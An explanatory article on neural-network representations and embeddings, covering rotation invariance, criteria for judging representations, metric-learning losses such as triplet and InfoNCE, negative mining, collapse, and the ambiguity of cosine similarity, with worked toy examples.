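# Learned representations: how to judge whether they are good and whether people can read them

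## What a learned representation is and what is asked of it

Given a photograph or a sentence, a neural network computes a list of numbers from the input, then another list from that one, and so on until it reaches an output. Each intermediate list is a representation of the input. People call these representations learned because training adjusts the network until its outputs are good, and the lists take whatever form helped. In a network with no connections that skip layers, everything after a given layer depends only on that layer's list, so later layers can't recover a detail missing from it.

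The form of the list matters as well as its content. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016), in the chapter *Representation Learning* of their textbook *Deep Learning*, compare dividing 210 by 6 with dividing CCX by VI. The problem is the same, but most people would start the Roman version by converting it to Arabic numerals. Their working rule is that "a good representation is one that makes a subsequent learning task easier". This is sensible, but it doesn't specify which task should be easier, who it should be easier for, or whether a person looking at the numbers could tell what they stand for.

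### The vocabulary

A network consists of layers. Each layer takes in a vector (a list of numbers), multiplies it by a table of weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each result, and passes the new vector on. The weights stay fixed once training ends, but the vector a layer produces, called its activation, changes with the input. The encoder is the part of the network that turns the input $x$ into the chosen vector $z$, written $z = f(x)$, and the head is whatever turns $z$ into an answer. Each number in $z$ is called a coordinate.

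An embedding is a representation meant to be stored and compared with others. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Choi and Duerig, 2026) describes Google's model of the same name, which maps text, images, video and audio into one space, with 3,072 numbers per item by default. A search tool built on such a model embeds every document once and stores the results. When a query arrives, the tool embeds it and returns its nearest neighbours, the stored vectors closest to it.

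"Closest" can mean several things. For two vectors $u$ and $v$ the usual measures are:

- Euclidean distance, $\|u-v\| = \sqrt{\sum_j (u_j - v_j)^2}$, the ordinary straight-line distance;
- the dot product, $u \cdot v = \sum_j u_j v_j$, which is large when both vectors are long and point the same way;
- cosine similarity, $\frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$, the dot product with the lengths divided out: 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle, −1 for opposite directions.

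A linear readout compares a weighted sum of a vector's coordinates with a threshold. It is the simplest useful head, and the final layer of a classifying network is typically one. To find out what a trained encoder's vectors contain, researchers often freeze the encoder and fit a linear readout on top. If such a simple rule succeeds, its success is due mostly to the representation.

### Four objects in two dimensions

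Suppose an encoder produces two numbers per object. The first is 1 for an animal and −1 for a vehicle, and the second is 1 for a large object and −1 for a small one. The right-hand column of the table gives the same four vectors after a 45-degree rotation of the plane, which sends $(a, b)$ to $\left(\frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}, \frac{a+b}{\sqrt2}\right)$.

| Object | Original vector | After the rotation |
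|---|---|---|
| Mouse | (1, −1) | (1.41, 0) |
| Elephant | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| Bicycle | (−1, −1) | (0, −1.41) |
| Truck | (−1, 1) | (−1.41, 0) |

Before the rotation, the mouse is a distance of 2 from the elephant, which is also an animal, 2 from the bicycle, which is also small, and 2.83 from the truck, which is neither an animal nor small. The rotation leaves these distances and those between the other three pairs unchanged. A linear readout also gives the same scores if we rotate its weights with the plane. For example, weights of (1, 0) gave both animals a score of 1 and both vehicles −1 before the rotation, and weights of (0.71, 0.71) give the same scores after it.

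The new coordinates are harder to interpret. The elephant and the bicycle both have 0 on the first, and the mouse and the truck both have 0 on the second, so no threshold on either coordinate separates animals from vehicles. The first coordinate now runs from small animal to large vehicle, with everything else in the middle, and it has no short name.

The same holds for any rotation in any number of dimensions. A rotation is multiplication by an orthogonal matrix $Q$, meaning $Q^\top Q = I$, so $(Qu)\cdot(Qv) = u^\top Q^\top Q v = u \cdot v$. Rotation thus preserves all dot products, distances and cosines. If a readout's weights $w$ are rotated along with the representations, every score also stays the same, because $(Qw)\cdot(Qv) = w \cdot v$. In *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints*, Papageorgiou (2026) proves this for prediction models that use embeddings,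 and advises readers to interpret the relationships between embeddings rather than individual coordinate values.

Coordinates can also be readable when distances are poor. Multiplying the size coordinate of the original vectors by 5 puts the mouse at (1, −5), the bicycle at (−1, −5) and the elephant at (1, 5). Both coordinates keep their meanings, and weights of (1, 0) still pick out the animals. But the mouse is now 2 away from the bicycle and 10 away from the elephant, so a search for things like a mouse returns the bicycle. Good distances therefore don't guarantee readable coordinates, or the reverse, and a working linear readout doesn't guarantee either.

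Measures of closeness can disagree. If we add a whale at (3, 3) to the original four, its cosine similarity with the elephant is 1, the highest possible, while the truck's is 0. But by Euclidean distance the truck is closer to the elephant, at 2 against the whale's 2.83. Scaling all vectors to length 1 makes every measure produce the same ranking, because then $\|u-v\|^2 = 2 - 2\,u\cdot v$. Google does this for its text embeddings, according to Google Cloud's *Get text embeddings*.

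Real networks are often like the rotated table. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of word embeddings, which assign one vector to each word. Multiplying the embeddings by any invertible matrix, and the weights that follow by its inverse, produces an identical model with entirely different coordinates. There is therefore no reason to expect any one coordinate to be special, and researchers have to look for meaningful directions instead, such as the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman". Coordinates do have a special status (a "privileged basis") in layers that apply a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately. This makes meanings more likely to line up with the coordinates, though often they don't.

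Talukder, Chlenski and Pe'er (2026), in *Objective-Specific Privileged Bases via Full-Prefix Matryoshka Learning*, trace the difficulty to the fact that many training objectives have the same value however the embedding space is rotated, so training favours no particular orientation. A second training run from a different random start can therefore end up in a different orientation. Zobnin (2017), in *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, warned that a coordinate whose meaning someone has worked out may lose that meaning when the model is retrained. *Word Embeddings* (2020) cautions that, for the same reason, the cosine between one word's vectors from two separate runs is not meaningful.

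In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each layer adds its result to a running vector called the residual stream. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) report in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that the coordinates of this vector are not arbitrary in practice, although the argument above implies they should be. They tentatively attribute this to the training algorithm, Adam, which rescales its updates separately for each coordinate. If that is right, a coordinate can stand out for reasons that have little to do with meaning.

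### Why "good" is hard to turn into a training objective

Training a model requires a score to improve. For a classifier, the obvious score, at least in principle, is the number of mistakes it makes. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) pointed out in *Representation Learning*, an early survey of the field, that a representation has no such score of its own. Its training objective is "far-removed from the ultimate objective", which is usually to train a classifier or other predictor on the representation later. They compared this to credit assignment in reinforcement learning, where a reward may arrive long after the actions that earned it.

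Suppose an encoder is trained only to separate animals from vehicles. It can do this perfectly by outputting a single number, 1 for the mouse and the elephant and −1 for the bicycle and the truck. But if somebody later wants to know which of the four will fit in a lift, no readout can give different answers for the mouse and the elephant, because they have the same representation.

*Beyond Task Success* (Meng, Austin and Achim, 2026) defines this precisely. Given a set of future tasks, two inputs belong to the same group if every task in the set has the same answer for both. A representation for those tasks only has to keep the groups apart. "Animal or vehicle" requires two groups. Adding "large or small" requires four, and further tasks can split groups but never merge them. Keeping the groups apart inside the encoder is not enough, because one readout rule has to work for all inputs. The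 45-degree rotation was harmless because all four objects turned together. If the mouse alone turns by 180 degrees, it lands on (−1, 1), where the truck is. Someone who knew about the turn could undo it, but a readout receives only the vector, so it can't tell the mouse from the truck.

Ridgeway (2016), in *A Survey of Inductive Biases for Factorial Representation-Learning*, observes that leaving the input unchanged is enough to represent it with perfect faithfulness. But the pixels of an elephant photograph represent the elephant in a form that hardly any simple readout can use. Bengio and colleagues recommended a compromise, which was to separate as many of the underlying factors as possible while discarding as little information as is practical. They reasoned that it is hard to know beforehand which features will matter, and that one representation may serve several tasks with different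 needs. They called how to translate this goal into a training criterion an open question.

People still disagree about whether a good representation should be defined in terms of tasks. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) treats definitions tied to a specific task as too limited, and judges a representation by how compactly it captures the structure of the data. Meng and colleagues hold that a representation is useful only relative to a stated family of tasks. In *Task Priors*, Patel and Balestriero (2025) try to average over tasks instead. They object that even a suite of 56 datasets covers only a small part of what users will want, and they assign a probability to every possible labelling of the data. A labelling is more probable if it tends to give the same label to inputs that a chosen reference model places close together.

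Counting the groupings in the toy example suggests why some such weighting is unavoidable. Four objects can form two non-empty groups in seven ways, and a linear readout of the original vectors can produce six of them. It fails on the seventh, mouse and truck against elephant and bicycle, because each pair occupies opposite corners of a square. That failure is a defect only if someone will need that grouping, and somebody has to guess whether anyone will. Patel and Balestriero make this guess by choosing a reference model, which is more convenient than drawing up a list of tasks. The textbook's compactness criterion is arguably also a guess, that later tasks will depend on the main structure of the data and seldom on its unusual details.

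### Six criteria

People can't test a representation on future tasks, so they judge it by properties that should help with many of those tasks or help a person check the representation.

| Criterion | The question it asks |
|---|---|
| Simplicity | Does the representation leave out what is irrelevant and arrange the rest so that a simple rule can use it? |
| Confidence | Can one tell from the vector how far to trust it for this input? |
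| Meaningful distance | Are two vectors close when, and only when, the inputs are alike in the way that matters? |
| Separated factors | Does each coordinate follow one underlying quantity, such as size, and ignore the others? |
| Agreement across models | Would another network, or the same one trained again, produce the same representation up to harmless changes such as a rotation? |
| Readability | Can a person find out what the vector encodes, and is that account true of the network? |

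A representation can separate its factors (researchers call this "disentangled") without being readable, because a coordinate might follow a single quantity that nobody has a word for. *Toy Models of Superposition*, by Elhage and colleagues, gives the example of AlphaFold, the protein-folding model, which could depend on some definite chemical structure that no chemist yet understands. Ridgeway requires two things of a readable representation. It must be unique, since it is hard to attach meaning to something that an equally valid alternative could replace, and its parts must correspond to named concepts. Even when the coordinates of a vector are not readable, a person may be able to read it through directions that cut across them or through a description in words.

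The criteria can conflict. MIT's *Representation Learning*, a set of course notes, remarks that a one-bit representation is as compact as possible but explains almost nothing. A less obvious conflict appears when we add a third coordinate, equal to the product of the first two, so that a linear readout can produce the grouping it previously could not. The mouse becomes (1, −1, −1), the elephant (1, 1, 1), the bicycle (−1, −1, 1) and the truck (−1, 1, −1), and a linear readout can now produce all seven groupings. But every object is now 2.83 away from every other, so the mouse is no closer to the elephant than to the truck, and distance carries no information. Scaling vectors to length 1, which made the distance measures agree, also has a drawback. If an encoder produced short vectors for inputs it handles badly, the scaling would erase that sign of low confidence.

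A representation can separate factors successfully and still be wrong for the task. Ridgeway gives the example of photographs of people who each tend to wear a certain style of glasses. A program that generates typical pictures of a person should treat the glasses as part of that person's identity, so a representation that separates the two loses information the program needs. The separation is useful for high-security face verification, because an impostor can put on the same glasses.

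## Training an embedding from judgments of similarity

When the size coordinate of the toy vectors was stretched by 5, a search for things like a mouse returned the bicycle, because nothing in the system specified that being an animal should count for more than being small. Metric learning supplies that information through examples. In *Distance Metric Learning with Application to Clustering with Side-Information*, Xing, Jordan and colleagues (2002) observed that the same data can often form clusters in many "plausible" ways, and that a user who disliked the clusters had to adjust the distance by hand. The paper proposed a more systematic method, in which the user gives examples of what they consider similar and an algorithm works out the distance.

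People now train an embedding from judgments of similarity in five steps. They decide what counts as similar, collect pairs or triplets of items that reflect that decision, choose a loss (the score that training minimizes), choose which dissimilar items to train against, and check that the embeddings haven't collapsed onto one another.

### Learning a distance with a matrix

The simplest version keeps the vectors as they are and learns only how to measure between them. The learned Mahalanobis distance between $x$ and $x'$ is

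$$d_M(x,x') = \sqrt{(x-x')^\top M\,(x-x')}$$

where $M$ is a square matrix that never yields a negative squared distance. If $M$ has 1s on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere, this is the Euclidean distance. Bellet, Habrard and Sebban (2013), in *A Survey on Metric Learning for Feature Vectors and Structured Data*, show that any such $M$ factors as $L^\top L$, so that $d_M(x,x') = \|Lx - Lx'\|$. Learning $M$ therefore amounts to learning a linear map $L$ and then measuring ordinary distance.

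In the stretched example, the mouse is at (1, −5), the elephant at (1, 5) and the bicycle at (−1, −5). Suppose $M$ has 1 and 0.01 on its diagonal. The mouse and the elephant differ by (0, 10), so their squared distance is 0.01 × 100 = 1. The mouse and the bicycle differ by (2, 0), so their squared distance is 1 × 4 = 4. The elephant is now at distance 1 from the mouse and the bicycle at distance 2, so the search returns the elephant.

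An algorithm finds $M$ from pairs marked similar or dissimilar, or from triplets of the form "A is more like B than like C". Xing and colleagues maximized the sum of the distances between dissimilar pairs while keeping the sum of the squared distances between similar pairs to at most 1. This problem is convex, so the search can't get stuck in an inferior solution, but their algorithm becomes impractical once the vectors have more than a modest number of coordinates. A popular later method, Large Margin Nearest Neighbors, has the more local aim of making each item closer to its few nearest neighbours from its own class than to items from other classes. According to Bellet and colleagues, it generally works very well, but it picks those neighbours by plain Euclidean distance, so it picks poor ones if that distance is a poor measure of similarity.

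A matrix can stretch, rotate and discard directions, but it can't satisfy every set of similarity judgments. Suppose the mouse should be close to the truck, the elephant close to the bicycle, and the two pairs far apart. In the original vectors, each pair sits at opposite corners of a square. A linear map turns the square into a parallelogram, whose mean squared diagonal is twice its mean squared side. The two diagonals can't both be shorter than all the sides, so no $M$ can produce this arrangement.

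### Replacing the matrix with a network

Deep metric learning replaces $Lx$ with the output of a network, $f(x)$, and measures the distance between two items as $\|f(x)-f(x')\|$, with both passed through the same network. Using a network removes the restriction to linear maps, but also the guarantee of finding the best solution. Most of these networks scale their outputs to length 1.

The best-known early example is *FaceNet*, a face recognition system from Google (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015). It maps each face to 128 numbers and was trained on 100 to 200 million cropped photographs of about 8 million people. Earlier systems learned to classify a fixed list of people, then used an intermediate layer to represent everyone else, in the hope that it would generalise. FaceNet's training instead adjusts the distances between faces directly. Two photographs are judged to show the same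 person if the distance between them is below a threshold, and this works even for people who were not in the training data.

Most methods take judgments of similarity from class labels or from augmentation (*FDSML*, 2026). Augmentation means altering an item at random, for instance by cropping a photograph in two different ways, and treating the two versions as a similar pair. Bellet and colleagues list cheaper signals, such as clicks on search results and citations between articles. Where class labels are expensive, one reason to collect triplets is that people may find it easier to compare items than to name them.

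### Four losses and what they reward

**Contrastive loss**, which dates from 2006, scores each pair separately. If the two embeddings are a distance $d$ apart, the cost is

$$d^2 \text{ for a similar pair}, \qquad [m-d]_+^2 \text{ for a dissimilar pair}.$$

Here $[a]_+$ means $a$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and $m$ is a chosen margin. With a margin of 1, a similar pair at distance 0.7 has a loss of 0.7² = 0.49. A dissimilar pair at the same distance has a loss of (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, which falls to 0 at distance 1 and stays there beyond it. The loss for a similar pair reaches 0 only when the distance is 0, so training keeps pulling each class towards a single point. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, give a more general form in which similar pairs have zero loss once they are within a threshold distance. They add that, in theory, a weakness of the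 loss is that it applies the same threshold to all pairs, however much their real similarity varies.

**Triplet loss** compares two distances. Each triplet has an anchor $a$, a positive $p$ that should be close to it, and a negative $n$ that should be farther away:

$$\big[\,\|f(a)-f(p)\|^2 - \|f(a)-f(n)\|^2 + m\,\big]_+$$

If the squared distances are 0.5 to the positive and 0.6 to the negative, FaceNet's margin of 0.2 gives a loss of 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.1. The positive is already closer than the negative, but the gap is smaller than the margin. The loss falls to zero if the negative moves to 0.7 or the positive moves to 0.4. Schroff and colleagues chose this loss because it lets one person's photographs spread out as pose and lighting change, as long as other people's stay farther away. They believed it suited faces better than a pairwise loss, though they hadn't compared the two directly.

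**InfoNCE**, also known as the N-pairs loss or NT-Xent, sets a multiple-choice question. Given the anchor, which of several candidates is its partner? If $s_p$ is the cosine similarity between the anchor and the positive, and $s_1, s_2, \dots$ are its similarities to the negatives, the cost is

$$-\log \frac{e^{s_p/\tau}}{e^{s_p/\tau} + \sum_i e^{s_i/\tau}}$$

The fraction is the probability given to the right answer, the positive, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the probability concentrates on the most similar candidates. If the positive has a similarity of 0.8 and the negatives have similarities of 0.6 and 0.1, then at a temperature of 0.1 the positive gets a probability of 0.88 and the loss is about 0.13. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability is 0.52 and the loss is about 0.65.

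Temperature also determines how strongly each negative repels the anchor, because the repulsion is proportional to the negative's share of the probability. At a temperature of 0.1, the negative with similarity 0.6 has about 150 times the share of the one with similarity 0.1, but at a temperature of 0.5 it has only 2.7 times as much. Unlike the losses with margins, InfoNCE never reaches exactly zero, so the negatives always repel the anchor at least slightly.

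**Supervised contrastive loss** extends this to several positives. Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, treat every item in the batch with the anchor's class label as a positive and average over them:

$$-\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} \log \frac{e^{s_p/\tau}}{\sum_{a} e^{s_a/\tau}}$$

$P$ is the set of positives, and the lower sum runs over everything in the batch except the anchor. Suppose the candidate at 0.6 belongs to the anchor's class. At a temperature of 0.1, the two positives contribute 0.13 and 2.13, so the loss is their average, 1.13. Nearly all of it comes from the farther positive. If its similarity also rises to 0.8, the loss drops to 0.69. The loss can hardly go lower, because the two positives have to share the probability and an even split gives a loss of log 2.

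Where the average is taken in the formula makes a large difference to accuracy. When Khosla and colleagues moved it from outside the logarithm to inside, accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, fell from 78.7% to 67.4%. On a larger network, training with their loss reached 81.4% accuracy, 0.8 points above the best published result for ordinary classification training on that network.

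### Choosing the negatives

Ten photographs of each of 1,000 people give about 900 million possible triplets. After a little training, most of these have zero loss, so they don't change the network's weights. Selecting the useful ones is called mining.

If the positive is at a squared distance of 0.5 from the anchor and the margin is 0.2, a negative at 0.9 is easy and gives a loss of 0. A negative at 0.3 is hard, since it is closer than the positive, and gives a loss of 0.4. A negative at 0.6 gives a loss of 0.1. Schroff and colleagues call it semi-hard because it is farther away than the positive, but by less than the margin.

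They searched for negatives within batches of around 1,800 faces, with about 40 of each selected person. Searching the whole training set for the hardest cases was infeasible, and they expected that it would mostly turn up mislabelled and badly photographed faces. Even within a batch, the hardest negatives could lead the network, early in training, to give every face the same vector, probably because this reduces the loss on hard triplets. If all vectors are equal, both distances are 0 and every triplet's loss is exactly the margin, 0.2. The hard triplet above has a loss of 0.4, so making all vectors equal would lower it. A semi-hard triplet's loss is always less than the margin, so the same change would raise it.

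Semi-hard negatives run out as training succeeds. Musgrave and colleagues cite earlier work that found this slowed progress, and that got better results by sampling negatives across a range of distances. InfoNCE and the supervised contrastive loss work with less care in choosing negatives. Khosla and colleagues show from the gradients that both losses automatically give more weight to hard examples, as the 150-to-1 ratio above illustrates.

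All of this assumes that the negatives are dissimilar. When the only pairs treated as similar are two versions of the same photograph, every other photograph in the batch counts as a negative. Those that show the same kind of thing are false negatives. In a random batch of 256 images from ten equally common classes, each image has about 25 false negatives on average. With 1,000 equally common classes, the average is about 0.25.

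Mining makes false negatives more harmful, because the candidates most similar to the anchor are also the most likely to be real matches. In the InfoNCE example at a temperature of 0.1, the candidate at 0.6 receives 99% of the weight given to negatives. If it is a second photograph of the same dog, nearly all of that weight goes to pushing apart two images that should be close together. Class labels fix this by making the candidate a positive, as in the supervised example, but they introduce a different risk.

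### Checking for collapse

Collapse, which can be partial or complete, means that inputs that should have different embeddings get the same one, or that embeddings use far fewer directions than are available.

In total collapse, the encoder gives every input the same vector. An encoder trained only on similar pairs can minimise its loss this way, which is the basic reason for including negatives. Under collapse, triplet loss equals its margin, contrastive loss is $m^2$ for every dissimilar pair and 0 for every similar one, and InfoNCE equals the logarithm of the number of candidates (1.10 for three). A loss that settles at one of these values is a warning, and an average cosine close to 1 between randomly chosen items confirms collapse. Choosing easier negatives can help prevent it, as can adding a penalty that grows when embeddings vary too little across a batch. Some methods that use no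 negatives rely on such a penalty.

Class collapse is harder to notice, because classification still works. All the animals share one vector and all the vehicles another, as in the encoder whose users couldn't find out which object would fit in a lift. Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, study the usual remedy, which is to mix the supervised loss with a self-supervised one that treats each item as its own class:

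$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{self}}$$

With $\alpha = 0$, the best arrangement puts each class at a single point. With $\alpha = 1$, it puts every item equally far from every other, so the classes can't be told apart. Lee and colleagues prove that, with classes of equal size and enough dimensions, the best arrangement for any mixture of the two losses lies on a single path between these extremes, at a position given by a number $\delta$ from 0 to 1. For two classes of two items each, the cosine is $1 - \tfrac{4}{3}\delta^2$ within a class and $-1 + \tfrac{2}{3}\delta^2$ between classes. At $\delta = 0$ these are 1 and −1. At 0.5 they are 0.67 and −0.83, so the items in a class differ while the classes remain far apart. At 1, both are −0.33. In their experiments, the spread of real embeddings followed the theory, and balancing the two losses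 improved performance on new tasks.

Embeddings can also collapse onto a few directions, which one can check by counting how many directions account for 99% of the variance. Gokhale (2025), in *MonoCon*, did this for two encoders trained with the supervised contrastive loss on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. A standard encoder needed 125 directions, while a version with an extra output network, whose outputs can never fall when its inputs rise, needed 14. Yet the accuracy of a classifier that took a vote among the five nearest neighbours fell only from 77.75% to 77.01%. Accuracy fell more, from 76.6% to 74.1%, when only the single nearest neighbour was used. A low count is therefore a reason to test an embedding further, but it doesn't prove that the embedding is damaged. Gokhale also saw the count drop sharply early in training and then partly recover, so a check at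 that stage could mislead.

### What contrastive training optimises

InfoNCE has two jobs, to bring partners together and to push everything else apart. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, turned this into two measurements for embeddings of length 1. Alignment is the average distance between partners, usually squared:

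$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{partners}}\,\|f(x)-f(y)\|^2$$

Uniformity measures how evenly the embeddings cover the sphere of all vectors of length 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}} = \log \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\; e^{-2\|f(x)-f(y)\|^2}$$

The second average is over items drawn independently at random, and lower is better for both. The uniformity score uses an exponential because the average squared distance can't always distinguish clustered items from evenly spread ones. The four toy objects, scaled to length 1, form a square, and the average squared distance between two random draws is 2. If an encoder puts both animals at one point and both vehicles at the opposite point, the average is still 2. The uniformity score is 0 if all four objects coincide, −0.69 for the two opposite points and −1.35 for the square.

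Alignment and uniformity conflict in the same example. If mouse is partnered with elephant and bicycle with truck, the two-point arrangement has a perfect alignment score of 0. The square has a worse alignment score, 2, but is better on uniformity.

Wang and Isola proved that, as the number of negatives $M$ grows, the InfoNCE cost minus $\log M$ approaches

$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{partners}}\big[f(x)^\top f(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{x^-}\, e^{f(x^-)^\top f(x)/\tau}\Big]$$

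where $x$ and $x^-$ are independent draws. The first term is lowest when partners coincide. The second is lowest when the embeddings cover the sphere evenly, if the encoder can achieve that. An older account held that contrastive training maximises the information that partners' embeddings share. It fits practice less well, since tightening that objective can make representations worse.

To test their account, Wang and Isola trained 306 encoders on STL-10, an image dataset, with different mixtures of losses. The encoders that classified best had good scores on both measurements. They also continued training an encoder that had been trained at a poor temperature. Improving only alignment or only uniformity made its accuracy worse, while improving both made it better. This second experiment is stronger evidence than the correlation because it changes one encoder instead of comparing many.

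On images, training directly on the two measurements worked about as well as InfoNCE or slightly better, with accuracies of 81.15% against 80.46% on STL-10 and 74.6% against 72.8% on a 100-class part of ImageNet. Accuracy wasn't very sensitive to the balance between the two measurements, but a much heavier weight on alignment caused total collapse. When the partners were neighbouring sentences from books, direct training did worse, reaching 73.8% on judging film reviews against 77.5% for the contrastive loss.

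This account does not explain why the training helps classification. When partners are two crops of one photograph, neither term draws photographs of two different dogs together, and the uniformity term pushes them apart. Presumably the network cannot easily map images that look alike to distant points, so they stay neighbours anyway.

### How much the choice of loss matters

By 2020, researchers had published many new losses, often claiming to more than double the accuracy of older ones. Musgrave and colleagues found that the comparisons were unfair. Newer papers often used stronger networks, larger embeddings or better augmentation than the methods they compared against. On CUB-200, a set of bird photographs, two commonly used networks differed by 7.6 points before any metric learning. Most papers also tuned their settings on the test data.

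The old losses had also suffered from weak implementations. Some of their low scores seemed to come from a 2016 paper, and later papers copied them. The 2016 implementation used only a third as many triplets as there were images in the batch. A batch of 32 images, four from each of eight classes, contains 2,688 triplets, of which this implementation would use about ten. It also set the triplet margin to 1, although the best value is usually around 0.1.

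Musgrave and colleagues tested 13 losses, and one combination of a loss with a mining method, using the same network, embedding size, batch size and augmentation. They tuned each loss on classes separate from the test classes and averaged ten runs. Many papers had claimed to more than double the accuracy of contrastive loss and to improve on triplet loss by nearly 50%. Under equal conditions, accuracy was close to flat across methods from 2006 to 2019. The 2006 contrastive loss scored highest on CUB-200, where the nearest neighbour belonged to the right species for 68.1% of queries. The best newer losses beat it on car models, by 85.5% to 81.8%, and on shop products, by 76.2% to 73.1%. Without any metric learning, the same network scored between 47% and 51% on the three datasets, so training on similarity improved accuracy much more than the choice of loss did.

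More recent comparisons look at the shape of the embeddings as well as the score. In *Comparing Contrastive and Triplet Loss*, Zeng (2025) trained small networks on artificial clusters and on MNIST (handwritten digits). Triplet loss left about 2.4 times as much spread within classes on the artificial data (0.074 against 0.031) and about twice as much on the digits. This fits the formulas, since contrastive loss penalizes any distance between similar items, while triplet loss falls to zero once the dissimilar item is farther away than the similar one by a set margin. Triplet loss also found the right class on the first attempt more often, with 91.9% against 84.3% on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and 34.2% against 31.5% on CUB-200. But Zeng gave both losses a margin of 1 and didn't tune them separately, so the gap in accuracy may partly reflect the margin.

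*Variance & Greediness* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a later and larger study, compared seven losses on five datasets. It trained a small network on top of a frozen pretrained image network. Each cell below gives the average spread within classes, measured by cosine distance, then the share of queries whose nearest neighbour had the right class.

| Loss | CIFAR-10 | Car models | Bird species | Tiny-ImageNet | Clothing |
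|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 0.07 / 92.5% | 0.40 / 31.6% | 0.39 / 51.4% | 0.35 / 70.3% | 0.28 / 88.5% |
| Triplet | 0.14 / 92.2% | 0.39 / 31.7% | 0.36 / 46.4% | 0.44 / 73.0% | 0.29 / 89.0% |
| InfoNCE | 0.11 / 92.3% | 0.58 / 23.6% | 0.52 / 46.1% | 0.41 / 74.2% | 0.27 / 87.5% |
| Supervised contrastive | 0.12 / 92.7% | 0.36 / 42.9% | 0.39 / 44.1% | 0.05 / 64.9% | 0.11 / 88.1% |
| N-pair | 0.09 / 91.3% | 0.30 / 10.9% | 0.24 / 21.9% | 0.18 / 43.7% | 0.09 / 84.9% |

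Zeng and colleagues conclude that triplet and supervised contrastive loss preserve more spread within classes, and that this helps when classes differ only in fine detail. Their results only partly support this. On cars and birds, the two datasets with such classes, InfoNCE left the most spread, and triplet loss left slightly less than plain contrastive loss. Supervised contrastive loss performed best on cars, but plain contrastive loss performed best on birds.

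Very tight classes seem to be a bad sign. N-pair loss, which this study treats separately from InfoNCE, had the lowest spread in the table for both cars and birds, and by far the worst retrieval. With two other losses, which tie each class to a central vector, the spread on cars was about 0.01 and retrieval found the right car model only 12% and 13% of the time. (The results for one of these, ArcFace, call for caution because its spread figures for birds are identical to those for contrastive loss on CIFAR-10, which looks like a copying error.) Among losses that left classes less tight, more spread didn't mean better retrieval.

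The two studies also got opposite results on birds. Triplet loss scored 2.7 points higher than contrastive loss in the 2025 study and 5 points lower in the 2026 study. The score for contrastive loss rose from 31.5% to 51.4% between the studies. The later one used the same type of frozen network but larger batches, longer training and a lower learning rate. Those settings evidently mattered more than the choice between the two losses, much as Musgrave and colleagues had found. Someone building an embedding would probably do better to tune one standard loss carefully than to try seven.

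### Where the notion of similarity comes from

None of these losses or checks can show whether the pairs express the right idea of similarity. Suppose one team pairs items by kind, the mouse with the elephant and the bicycle with the truck, while another pairs them by size, the mouse with the bicycle and the elephant with the truck. Each team can train an encoder that puts both items of one pair at a single point and both items of the other pair at the opposite point. The two encoders then have the same loss, perfect alignment and a uniformity score of −0.69, but a search for things like a mouse returns the elephant with the first encoder and the bicycle with the second.

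The decision is easier to overlook with augmentation, because nobody labels anything. If the random alterations include changes of colour, training rewards the encoder for ignoring colour, which may help it recognise cars but makes it poorly suited to sorting ripe fruit from unripe. Pairs that come from clicks reflect whatever made people click, which may be a striking picture or a high place in the results. FaceNet pairs photographs of the same person in different poses and lighting, so training rewards the network for ignoring pose and lighting. Someone who wanted to find faces turned the same way would have to retrain it on different pairs.

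## Checking what a distance between embeddings means

Two products can have embeddings with a cosine of 0.98 without being nearly the same, even when the model does its own job very well. Training may have left the cosine free to take almost any value, or the space may have too few dimensions for all the comparisons people want to make. The score may also reflect a kind of similarity that people don't recognise.

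### Whether training fixes the score

Suppose a shop gives each toy and each customer a vector, and predicts a customer's interest in a toy from the dot product. The toy elephant is at (1, 1) and the toy mouse at (1, −1). One customer is also at (1, 1), so their predicted interest is 2 for the elephant and 0 for the mouse. Another is at (1, −1), and their predictions are the reverse. The cosine between the toys is 0, which seems reasonable, since they appeal to different people.

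If we divide the second coordinate of both toys by 10 and multiply the second coordinate of both customers by 10, the elephant moves to (1, 0.1) and the first customer to (1, 10). Their dot product is still 1 + 1 = 2. All four predictions stay the same, but the cosine between the toys is now (1 − 0.01)/1.01 = 0.98. If we instead multiply the toys' second coordinate by 10 and divide the customers' by 10, the cosine is −0.98. All these versions make the same predictions, so no sales data could show that one is better than another.

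Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed that some common training objectives allow exactly this. They studied matrix factorization, which approximates a table $X$ of users' choices using one vector per user and one per item. Training normally adds a penalty on large numbers, to prevent overfitting, and the two usual versions differ in where the penalty falls:

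$$\|X - XAB^\top\|^2 + \lambda\,\|AB^\top\|^2$$

$$\|X - XAB^\top\|^2 + \lambda\,\big(\|XA\|^2 + \|B\|^2\big)$$

The rows of $XA$ are the user vectors, the rows of $B$ are the item vectors, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The first objective depends on $A$ and $B$ only through their product, so stretching a coordinate in one and shrinking it by the same factor in the other does not change its value. If the model has as many coordinates as items, one such rescaling makes the cosine between any two different items zero, so by this measure each item is similar only to itself.

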